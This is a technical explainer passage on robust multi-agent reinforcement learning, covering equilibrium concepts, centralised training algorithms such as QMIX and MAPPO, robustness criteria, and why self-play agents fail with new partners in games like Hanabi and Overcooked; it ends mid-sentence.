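# Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning under changed partners and environments

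## How several agents learn in a shared environment

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents (programs that choose actions) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents might control warehouse robots, cars at a junction or soldiers in a video game, and their interests may coincide, conflict or partly overlap. Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with what happens after training, when the environment or the other agents differ from those in training.

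### Policy, return and value

Take a warehouse robot in an aisle that ends at a door. At each time step it can go forward one cell or wait, and it earns a reward of 10 when it passes through the door. Its policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; "always go forward" is one such rule. Its return is the sum of its rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

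$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under the policy π. With γ = 0.9 and a robot that always goes forward, the cell next to the door has value 10, the cell behind it 9 and the one behind that 8.1. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows π. Next to the door, going forward has value 10 and waiting one step has value 9. Most learning algorithms estimate one of these functions from experience, or adjust the policy directly towards actions that brought higher returns.

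Suppose a second robot reaches the same door from another aisle. The door admits one robot at a time, and if both go at once, both stay where they are and earn nothing. The first robot's policy has not changed, but the value of that policy now depends on the robot's partner (any other agent in the environment). When the first robot is next to the door, "always go forward" is worth 10 with a partner that always waits, about 9.1 with one that tosses a coin at every step, and 0 with one that also always goes forward, because the two block each other forever. This is why *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) defines each agent's value function relative to the joint policy, the full list of every agent's policy.

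### Markov games and Dec-POMDPs

The standard model of several agents learning in a shared environment is the Markov game, a kind of stochastic game. It has a set of $n$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function $r_i(s,a)$ for each agent $i$ and a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$. At every step, all agents act at once. Their joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ and the current state determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state, regardless of earlier states and actions. Agents with the same reward function are teammates, and two agents whose rewards always sum to zero are opponents. Many games include both relations.

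Real teams rarely see the whole state. The robots in the example cannot see into each other's aisles. Cooperative problems of this kind are modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives the full definition. The model keeps the states, actions and transitions, gives the whole team a single reward, and adds a set of observations for each agent and a function that gives the probability of each observation. An agent's policy maps its own history of actions and observations, $h_i$, to its next action. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history.

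Finding the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP is far harder than in the fully observed case. Amato illustrates this by counting policies. An agent with two actions, two possible observations and five time steps has about 4 billion policies, and a team of two such agents has about $2 \times 10^{19}$ joint policies. Practical methods therefore compute approximate solutions.

### What counts as a solution

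A lone agent's best policy has the highest expected return. With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, so researchers use game-theoretic conditions on the joint policy. Let $U_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected return under the joint policy $\pi$, and let the subscript $-i$ denote all agents except $i$.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone:

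$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and policy } \pi_i'$$

In one such equilibrium, the first robot goes at once and the second follows one step later, and in another the order is reversed.

A correlated equilibrium adds a mediator, such as a traffic light. The mediator draws a joint action from a distribution μ and tells each agent only its own part. No agent gains from any rule $\xi_i$ for swapping the action it hears for a different one:

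$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[r_i(\xi_i(a_i), a_{-i})] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[r_i(a)] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } \xi_i$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent must decide whether to obey before it hears the recommendation. Its only alternative is to commit to some fixed action $a_i'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[r_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[r_i(a)] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } a_i'$$

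The last two lines describe a game with a single move. In a Markov game, policies replace actions and returns replace rewards. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) works through the game of Chicken, which shows how a mediator can raise both players' average payoffs. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6; if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7; if neither swerves, each gets 0. In the only Nash equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, each stays on course with probability 1/3 and gets about 4.67 on average. If a mediator instead picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and tells each driver their own move, each gets 5 on average. A driver told to swerve has no reason to disobey, because swerving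 then averages 4 and staying on course averages 3.5.

Weaker equilibrium concepts, such as correlated equilibrium, are also easier to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for problems of that class, while a correlated equilibrium can be found by linear programming. For this reason, much of the theory of robust equilibria, which replace an agent's ordinary return with its worst-case return, also focuses on the weaker concepts.

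All three conditions concern an agent that deviates for its own gain while the others do not change their behaviour. Outside two-player zero-sum games, they do not limit how much an agent can lose when a partner deviates. Murphy adds that in games with many steps, an equilibrium need not specify sensible behaviour in situations that equilibrium play never reaches.

### Independent learning

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each one a single-agent algorithm and let it treat the others as part of its environment. In independent Q-learning, for example, each agent keeps its own estimate of $Q$. After every step, it moves that estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

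The trouble is that this environment changes while the agent learns. The transition function that agent $i$ faces is an average over what the others do:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Whenever a partner updates its policy $\pi_j$, $T_i$ changes, even though the world itself, $T$, does not. Stored experience becomes outdated because it reflects how partners used to behave. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) notes that independent Q-learning therefore has no guarantee of convergence, even with unlimited exploration, but that it is a surprisingly strong baseline in practice.

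At the other extreme, one could train the whole team as a single agent that picks joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions, and the policy needs every agent's observations at every step. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) reports unsatisfactory results from both extremes when the team gets only one shared reward.

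### Centralised training with decentralised execution

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) as the dominant design for cooperative problems. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's actions. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone. Four CTDE algorithms recur throughout the literature on robustness. MADDPG and MAPPO train policies with the help of centralised critics, which are networks that estimate values from more information than any one agent has. VDN and QMIX factorise the team's value function.

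*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG. Each agent has a policy that uses only the agent's own observation and, during training, a critic $Q_i$ that uses all agents' observations and actions. The algorithm shifts the agent's action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Given everyone's actions, the next state no longer depends on how the partners chose them, so the critic's learning problem remains stationary even while policies change. Amato reports that few people still use MADDPG itself, though its centralised critic is still used.

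MAPPO is the multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the value function predicted. PPO keeps learning stable by removing the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one update. MAPPO's value function receives global information during training, whereas the value function in the independent version, IPPO, receives only local observations.

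A value-decomposition network (VDN) represents the team's action-value as a sum of one function per agent, $Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. Training fits the sum to the team's reward, and each agent then picks the action with the highest $Q_i$. QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network that can combine the individual values in more complicated ways, as long as $Q_{tot}$ never falls when any $Q_i$ rises. Non-negative mixing weights guarantee this, and they can depend on the full state. The mixing network is used only during training.

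Both methods rely on a condition that Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named individual-global-max (IGM). The best joint action must be the one the agents reach when each maximises its own function:

$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{tot}(h, a) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big)$$

A sum satisfies this condition, since making every term as large as possible makes the total as large as possible. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) builds on the condition for teams that must cope with a changed environment.

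Sums and monotone mixtures are sufficient for IGM but not necessary, and restricting a method to them can lead to worse decisions. Rashid and colleagues tested VDN on a two-step game in which the first move leads either to a guaranteed payoff of 7 or to a second choice where good coordination yields 8. A sum could not fit the payoffs of the second choice, so VDN estimated the outcome worth 8 at 6.51 and chose the guaranteed 7. QMIX can represent that game exactly, but it cannot represent the door problem if the team earns 10 when exactly one robot goes and nothing otherwise. Going is then the better action for the first robot when the second waits and the worse one when the second goes, and no monotone mixture can represent this reversal. Later methods such as QTRAN and QPLEX relax the restriction.

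### Self-play

None of these algorithms specifies which partners an agent should train with. The usual choice is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. In chess, one network can play both sides, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. According to Murphy, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything. In games with hidden information or mixed interests, it can cycle without converging, and the resulting policies may be easy to exploit. In cooperative games, teammates that learn together tend to settle on a shared convention, such as a rule for which robot goes first.

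### Two test environments

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, uses battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit is controlled by a separate agent, which has a limited field of view and must cooperate with its teammates against a fixed computer opponent. The team earns reward for dealing damage, for each enemy killed and, most of all, for winning. *Shapley Machine* (2025) lists bonuses of 10 points per kill and 200 for a win.

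Overcooked, based on the video game of the same name, puts two cooks in a grid kitchen, where they fetch ingredients, fill a pot, plate the soup and deliver it for a shared reward. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks must divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

SMAC results also show how much centralised training adds. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that MAPPO and IPPO did at least as well as QMIX on most maps. MAPPO and IPPO usually performed similarly, but there were exceptions, such as the map with 27 marines against 30, where MAPPO won 93.8% of its evaluation battles, IPPO 69.5% and QMIX 39.1%.

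### What training leaves out

The agents earned those win rates on the same maps, against the same opponent and with the same teammates as in training. On the corridor map, MAPPO won every evaluation battle in the median run. Six units face twenty-four there and, as *SMACv2* (2022) explains, must block a narrow passage to avoid being swarmed. A perfect score on this map doesn't show how the same team would perform on open ground, or with a different program controlling one of the units.

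Standard training maximises $J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G_i]$, an average over one transition function and the current partners' behaviour, so it does not account for other environments or partners. Lowe and colleagues warned in 2017 that agents in competitive games can learn strong policies by overfitting to their competitors, and that these policies may fail when the competitors change strategy. Cooperating agents run the same risk. For example, a robot that learned to go through a door first earns 10 with a partner that learned to wait for it. If it is paired with a robot from a separate training run that also learned to go first, neither gets through.

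## What it means for a policy to be robust

Whether a policy is robust depends on which change is meant. A robot that always goes forward at the door does slightly worse when the floor is slippery but fails completely when its partner also goes forward. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines robustness as the ability to cope with variation in the environment, and ties it to specific uncertainties such as a varying physical parameter. A claim that a policy is robust is incomplete unless it states what changes, who or what chooses the change, how large the set of possible changes is, and how the results across that set are combined into a single score.

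### What changes, and who chooses the change

| What changes | Example at the door |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | The floor is slippery, so a robot that goes forward sometimes stays where it is |
| Reward | A collision, which used to cost nothing, now costs 5 |
| Observation | A faulty sensor places the robot one cell too far back |
| Action | The robot's policy selects "wait", but its motor moves it forward |
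| Message | A radio signal that the partner is waiting never arrives |
| Partner's policy | The partner comes from another training run and also goes first |

These categories overlap. A slipping wheel can count as a change in the dynamics or in the action, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that an external force can also represent uncertain dynamics. For rewards, it matters whether the change affects the actual reward or only the reward the agent observes. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with over sixty tasks, distinguishes the two. A corrupted reward signal misleads an agent that is still learning but has no effect on a finished policy that does not take rewards as input.

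The change may come from chance, such as random sensor noise, or from a fixed shift, such as a robot whose torso is longer than the simulated one. It may also come from an adversary that picks each perturbation to lower the agent's return. An adversary can do more harm than chance even when both are limited to the same set of perturbations. In one test, Gu and colleagues disturbed the observations of a simulated four-legged robot with noise between 0.2 and 0.8. A language model that received the robot's state and reward chose noise that lowered the return more than noise drawn uniformly from that range. Attacks every 100 steps also did more damage than attacks every 500 steps.

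### How large the set is

For uncertain dynamics, the uncertainty set usually contains every transition function within some radius of the nominal one. A larger radius covers more transition functions but can leave the agent with nothing useful to learn.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can recover from a hard push or a blank sensor. On the bridge, the same perturbation makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. If a slightly longer route exists, the agent should learn to take it. If the bridge is the only route, the perturbations there must be weak enough to allow a crossing. But perturbations that are too weak everywhere do not make the agent more robust.

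An uncertainty set of the same radius can be harmless in one state and ruinous in another. In a grid world with a fairly large uncertainty set, standard worst-case planning produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal. Schott and colleagues instead limit the adversary in each state, so that a fraction α of the gap between the nominal and the worst-case value remains attainable. If the agent could earn 10 in the nominal environment and 0 in the worst case, then with α = 0.3 it must still be able to earn at least 3. With this limit, the agent reached the goal in the grid world.

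### Expected return, worst case and regret

Let $u$ be one case from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, such as one perturbation or one type of partner, and let $J(\pi,u)$ be the expected return of policy π in that case. Three criteria for choosing a policy are common:

$$\text{Expected return:} \quad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}[J(\pi,u)]$$

$$\text{Worst-case return:} \quad \max_\pi \; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi,u)$$

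$$\text{Maximum regret:} \quad \min_\pi \; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \big[ \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',u) - J(\pi,u) \big]$$

Only the first needs a probability distribution $P$ over the cases. Regret is how far a policy's performance in each case falls short of the best response, the policy one would choose knowing the case in advance.

Suppose an agent has three actions and meets a partner of type x or type y. Action A gives a reward of 10 with x and 0 with y, B gives 4 with both, and C gives 7 with x and 3 with y. The partner is type x with probability 0.9.

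| Action | Expected return | Worst case | Regret against x | Regret against y | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = **9** | 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4 | **4** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 6 |
| C | 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6 | 3 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | **3** |

Each criterion selects a different action. If the agent may randomise, it can lower its maximum regret further, to 2, by choosing A with probability 1/3 and C otherwise.

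The regret criterion differs from expected return because it uses the maximum regret rather than the average. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROTATE* that minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return, because the value of the best response does not depend on the agent's policy. In the example, an agent that knew the type in advance would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 on average. A falls short of that by 0.4, C by 2.8 and B by 5.4, so average regret ranks them in the same order as expected return.

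A distributionally robust criterion lies between the average and the worst case. It maximises the expected return under the worst distribution within a stated distance, or radius, of the nominal one. Suppose the nominal probability of x is 0.9. If the true probability could be up to 0.3 lower, the worst case is 0.6, where A still has the highest expected return, at 6, against 5.4 for C and 4 for B. If it could be 0.5 lower, C is best with 4.6, and A and B both earn 4. If it could be 0.7 lower, B is best with 4, while C earns 3.8 and A earns 2. Any of the three actions can therefore be distributionally robust, so the term is ambiguous unless the radius is also reported.

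*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compared the criteria in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The nine training partners included one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that copies the other player's last move.

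| What training optimised | Average return | Worst-case return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | **8.54** | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Worst-case return | 7.69 | **3.00** | 9.00 |
| Maximum regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | **3.79** |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |

Each policy did best on the measure it was trained for. The worst-case policy mostly defects, which secures at least 1 per round. Its worst-case training paired it only with the partner that always defects, so it never learned a good response to cooperation and has a regret of 9.

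Villin and colleagues then tested the policies with 512 new partners that behave much like the training partners. The worst-case policy had the highest average return, 8.34, compared with 8.07 for the policy trained on the average. Its worst-case return was still 3. Their theory limits the drop in worst-case return to $\epsilon T^2 r_{max}/2$, where ε is the distance between new and training partners, $T$ the number of rounds and $r_{max}$ the largest reward. With ε = 0.5, three rounds and a largest reward of 5, the permitted drop is 11.25. Returns in this game cannot fall below 0, so the bound guarantees nothing here.

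Villin and colleagues recommend the worst-case criterion where results below some threshold are unacceptable, as in surgery. Regret is the better measure when the agent should do nearly as well as each case allows. It also takes more work to calculate, because it requires computing or estimating a best response to every case.

### Why partners differ from the rest of the environment

A new partner changes the transition function $T_i$ that an agent faces, so the uncertainty set could in principle include partners like any other perturbation. In practice, changing partners raises problems that changing the floor or the sensors does not.

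Partners can adapt to what a robot has learned, while physical conditions such as a slippery floor do not. An opponent can learn to exploit a robot's habit, and a teammate can learn to work around it. A robot that always goes forward does well with a partner that gives way after two collisions and badly with one that never gives way. Many uncertainty sets leave out such behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that teammates respond only to the current state.

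Partners can also make every policy fail. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, present a small cooperative game in which one of the partner's actions, E, gives a reward of −1 whatever the agent does. An adversarial partner always plays E, so every policy has the same worst case and the agent learns nothing from it. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in a simulated arena, where an agent trained to do badly with certain partners can end the episode at once by leaving the arena.

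This behaviour is implausible in a real teammate, because a teammate shares the agent's goal. Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow only rational partners, those whose policy is a best response to at least one policy the agent could have. This excludes E, and the agent can then guarantee itself 0.5 by choosing each of its two actions with equal probability. In a two-player zero-sum game, the restriction makes no difference, because an opponent that minimises the agent's return is already playing its own best response.

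Another solution is to use regret. If a partner ruins every policy equally, the best response does no better than any other policy and regret is zero, so that partner does not affect the maximum. Some sabotage can still raise regret. Wang and colleagues show that a partner can cooperate well with its best response but obstruct the agent in training in states that arise only with that agent. Their method of training with generated partners limits this by also requiring competence in those states.

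Even sensible partners can require incompatible behavior. Wang and colleagues describe two agents that each pick one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones. If one possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no single policy suits both.

Restricting the set to rational or competent partners is reasonable when the other agents work properly. It would be a mistake for a team that must cope with a broken motor or a hijacked robot, because the affected partner may not act rationally.

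### One agent heavily or all agents slightly

In a team, the size of a perturbation also depends on how it is spread across agents. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) perturb either all agents with a strength of 0.1 or a single agent with a strength of 0.2. For actions, strength is the probability $\epsilon$ that an agent follows a disturbed policy $\hat{\pi}$ instead of its own policy $\pi$, giving $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$.

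Whether it is worse to perturb every agent slightly or one agent heavily depends on the task. Suppose that, in a team of ten, a slight perturbation makes an agent choose a wrong action 10% of the time, independently of the others, and a heavy one does so 20% of the time. If a step succeeds only when all ten agents act correctly, perturbing all of them slightly leaves a success rate of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while perturbing one heavily leaves 80%. If success depends on one agent, such as a unit that blocks a passage, the slight perturbation leaves 90%, and a heavy perturbation of that agent leaves 80%.

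The two cases also call for different defences. When every agent errs occasionally, each must tolerate small mistakes. When one agent errs often, its teammates may have to identify it and take over its job. Li and colleagues found that doing well under one kind of perturbation did not reliably mean doing well under the other.

### Robustness, resilience and adaptation

Li and colleagues separate how well a team performs during a perturbation from how well it recovers afterwards. They define robustness as

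$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,u} \Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 \Big] \Big]$$

and resilience as

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim \rho_u} \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \Big[ \sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_{t_u} = s_u \Big] \Big]$$

In the first formula, the episode begins in an ordinary starting state, drawn from $\rho_0$, and the perturbation $u$ continues throughout. In the second, the perturbation pushes the team into a state $s_u$ by time $t_u$ and then stops. For a power grid, robustness is how much power it keeps supplying during an earthquake, and resilience is how well it restores supply afterwards.

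A team can be robust or resilient without being both. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, small adversarial errors in the observations of two quadrotor drones kept them from holding their positions at their goals. Once the errors stopped, the drones flew to their goals normally, so they were resilient but not robust. In another test, the drones coped with extra and larger obstacles but overshot when they restarted close to the goal without those obstacles, so they were robust but not resilient. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels of these two cases.) The second failure seems to reflect trouble with an unfamiliar starting point more than poor recovery from damage, and Li and colleagues regard resilience as a form of generalisation.

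Both formulas average over perturbations, whereas much of the theory of robust learning concerns the worst case. A policy can therefore score high on robustness in Li and colleagues' sense and still perform very poorly under one particular perturbation. The averaging is easy to miss because some of the perturbations come from an adversary and because, for changes to the environment, Li and colleagues report the worst of 50 sampled runs.

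Adaptation means changing behaviour during deployment in response to what the agent observes. In *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) use "adaptability" more broadly, for instance for a training method that still works when the number of agents grows. They also complain that researchers define robustness and related terms inconsistently.

A robust policy need not adapt. Action B earns 4 against either partner, so the agent can play it without knowing the partner's type. But adaptation can make a policy much better. Suppose the agent plays ten rounds with the same partner and sees its payoff after each. It can play C once, infer the type from whether it got 7 or 3, and then switch to A against x or B against y. This earns 7 + 9 × 10 = 97 against x and 3 + 9 × 4 = 39 against y. Its maximum regret over the ten rounds is 3, compared with 30 for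 playing C every time. Playing B throughout is still slightly better by the worst-case criterion, because it guarantees 40 rather than 39.

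## Why policies trained together fail with new partners

Agents that learn together can fail in two ways that are often confused. During training, each agent's partners keep changing their policies, so the problem it is trying to solve keeps changing too. After training, the partners' policies may be fixed, but the agent may never have trained with those partners. A method that solves the first problem may not help with the second.

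### Moving dynamics during training

The transition function $T_i$ that an independent learner faces averages over its partners' current policies, so it changes whenever they learn. Let $\pi_j^k$ be partner $j$'s policy after $k$ updates, and let $T_i^k$ be the resulting transition function. The same averaging applies to the agent's rewards:

$$r_i^k(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j^k(a_j \mid s)$$

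*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy stays the same.

Proofs that Q-learning converges for a single agent rely on a fixed target. On average, each update moves the agent's estimate $Q$ towards

$$(B_k Q)(s, a_i) = r_i^k(s, a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_i^k(s' \mid s, a_i) \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

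If the partners never change, $B_k$ is the same operator at every step. Applying it to any two estimates shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor of γ, so repeated application leads to a single fixed point, the correct values. If the partners do change, each $B_k$ has its own fixed point $Q^*_k$. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the estimate after $k$ steps. After one full application of the operator,

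$$e_{k+1} \le \gamma e_k + \max_{s,a_i} \big| Q^*_{k+1}(s,a_i) - Q^*_k(s,a_i) \big|$$

The old error still shrinks, but the last term adds the distance the right answer has moved in the meantime. If it moves by δ at every step, the bound converges to δ/(1 − γ), or 10δ for γ = 0.9. The error would vanish if the partners stopped changing, but they are learning too, and whether they stop depends on agent $i$.

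Two robots at the door can get stuck in this way. Suppose the team earns 10 when exactly one of them goes and nothing otherwise, and both are waiting. Each robot expects the team to earn 10 if it goes while the other waits, so both go and block each other. Each then sees that its partner went and responds by waiting, so both wait again. The team never earns anything, even though each robot responds correctly to what its partner just did.

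Real learners change their policies gradually and explore at random, which can break such cycles. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Selective Overview of Theories and Algorithms*, also note a few special settings in which independent learners do converge.

### Best responses to absent partners

Once a partner's policy stops changing, the dynamics $T_i$ are constant and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Changing dynamics therefore cannot explain why an agent fails with a new partner whose policy is fixed.

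Self-play searches for a pair of policies with a high joint return $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, so the agent learns a best response to $\pi_2$. Its return with a new partner is $J(\pi_1, \pi_2')$, which training never measured. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this as a shift in the distribution of trajectories. The agent learns from the situations that the co-adapted policies produce, and a new partner leads it into different situations.

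Agents can fail with new partners even when training converges to an optimal joint policy. *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) gives independent learners an update that provably converges to such a policy. But if a game has several optimal joint policies, two training runs can converge to different ones, and an agent from one run may fail when paired with an agent from the other.

Agents can fail with a new partner even when that partner's policy never changes. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) paired transformer-based agents with partners whose policies stayed fixed throughout each interaction. Such agents can adjust their behaviour based on the history of play, without further training. With unfamiliar teammates in a version of Overcooked, they often did worse than random baselines and showed no clear improvement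 as play went on.

### Measuring the loss by swapping partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this failure called joint-policy correlation. For a two-player game, it works as follows:

1. Train several pairs of agents in separate runs that differ only in the random seed.
2. Make a matrix in which each row is a player 1 from one run and each column is a player 2 from one run.
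3. Play 100 episodes with every combination and enter the two players' average total reward.
4. Compute the mean of the diagonal, $\bar{D}$, where the players trained together, and the mean of the other entries, $\bar{O}$, where they did not.

The average proportional loss is then

$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

Lanctot and colleagues applied it to independent learners in three grid-world games. In laser tag, a player earns a point for hitting the other player twice with a light beam. In gathering, players collect apples. In pathfind, both players earn a point when both have reached their destinations. Players see 17 cells ahead, 10 to each side and 2 behind.

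| Game and map | Trained together | Trained separately | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The two means for small3 actually give 60.7%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

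The loss in laser tag grew with the size of the map, as the players saw less of the map. Lanctot and colleagues presume that gathering and pathfind avoided this loss because they require no coordination. A player can collect apples or walk to its destination without knowing what the other will do, whereas in laser tag the right move depends on where the other player is heading. Pathfind is the more informative exception, since its players share their reward and still lose almost nothing. In laser tag, where the players score against each other, the measure adds up both players' points, so it cannot show which of them did worse.

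Self-play agents can also do well with partners they didn't train with in more realistic tasks. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving agents with five random seeds and found that they drove about as successfully with agents from other seeds as with agents from their own. This may be because roads constrain many choices that would otherwise be arbitrary.

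Later work usually reports the plain difference between average self-play and cross-play scores, which still makes sense when scores are negative. Both measures use a different seed as a stand-in for an agent built by someone else. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this substitution is fair. They made 22 versions of one algorithm by varying details such as the network architecture and learning-rate schedule, trained each with 8 seeds, and discarded the 11 versions that did badly in self-play. In the cooperative game Yokai, there was no meaningful difference between the average score of agents paired within the same version (4.89) and across versions (4.85).

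That result is reassuring, but it comes from Other-Play, an algorithm designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. Ordinary self-play may be more sensitive. In one Overcooked kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues trained two sets of self-play agents that differed in how strongly training encouraged random actions. Agents from the same set often worked well together, but agents from different sets were completely incompatible.

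### The lever game

Policies trained together can fail with new partners even in a game where each player moves only once. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, the reward is 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, it is 0.

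A pair in self-play soon settles on one of the levers that pay 1, and from then on it earns the maximum every time. Which lever it settles on is an accident of the run. If all nine are equally likely, two agents from separate runs earn on average

$$9 \times \left( \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9} \right) \times 1 = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11$$

The joint-policy correlation loss is 89%, although every agent has learned an optimal policy for its own partner. Two agents from different runs would earn 0.9 if both chose the odd lever, but self-play never selects it because agents trained together earn more from any other lever. Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 seeds and found that self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

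An agent cannot solve this problem alone. If its partner was trained by ordinary self-play, pulling the odd lever earns 0, because that partner never pulls it. The odd lever is the right choice only if the other designer also prepared their agent for unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues assume this and ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on before building their agents.

Larger games allow far more conventions. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in order. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 out of a possible 25 points with the partners they had trained alongside, and 2.52 with one another's partners. In one mismatch, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but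 its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

The self-play score did not indicate that the policies would do poorly with new partners. When Hu and colleagues added a side task to the same method, predicting whether a card was playable, the self-play score barely changed, to 24.09, but the cross-play score rose to 17.65.

Even a good cross-play score can overestimate how well an agent will play with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play with a self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds. With the club members, it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended early because the team had lost all its lives.

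### Self-play agents and people in Overcooked

The best-known early evidence comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), for which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the Overcooked test environment. They wanted to know why agents trained by self-play could beat human experts at Go without ever having played a human in training.

Their answer was that competition is forgiving. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ can only gain when the opponent does something else:

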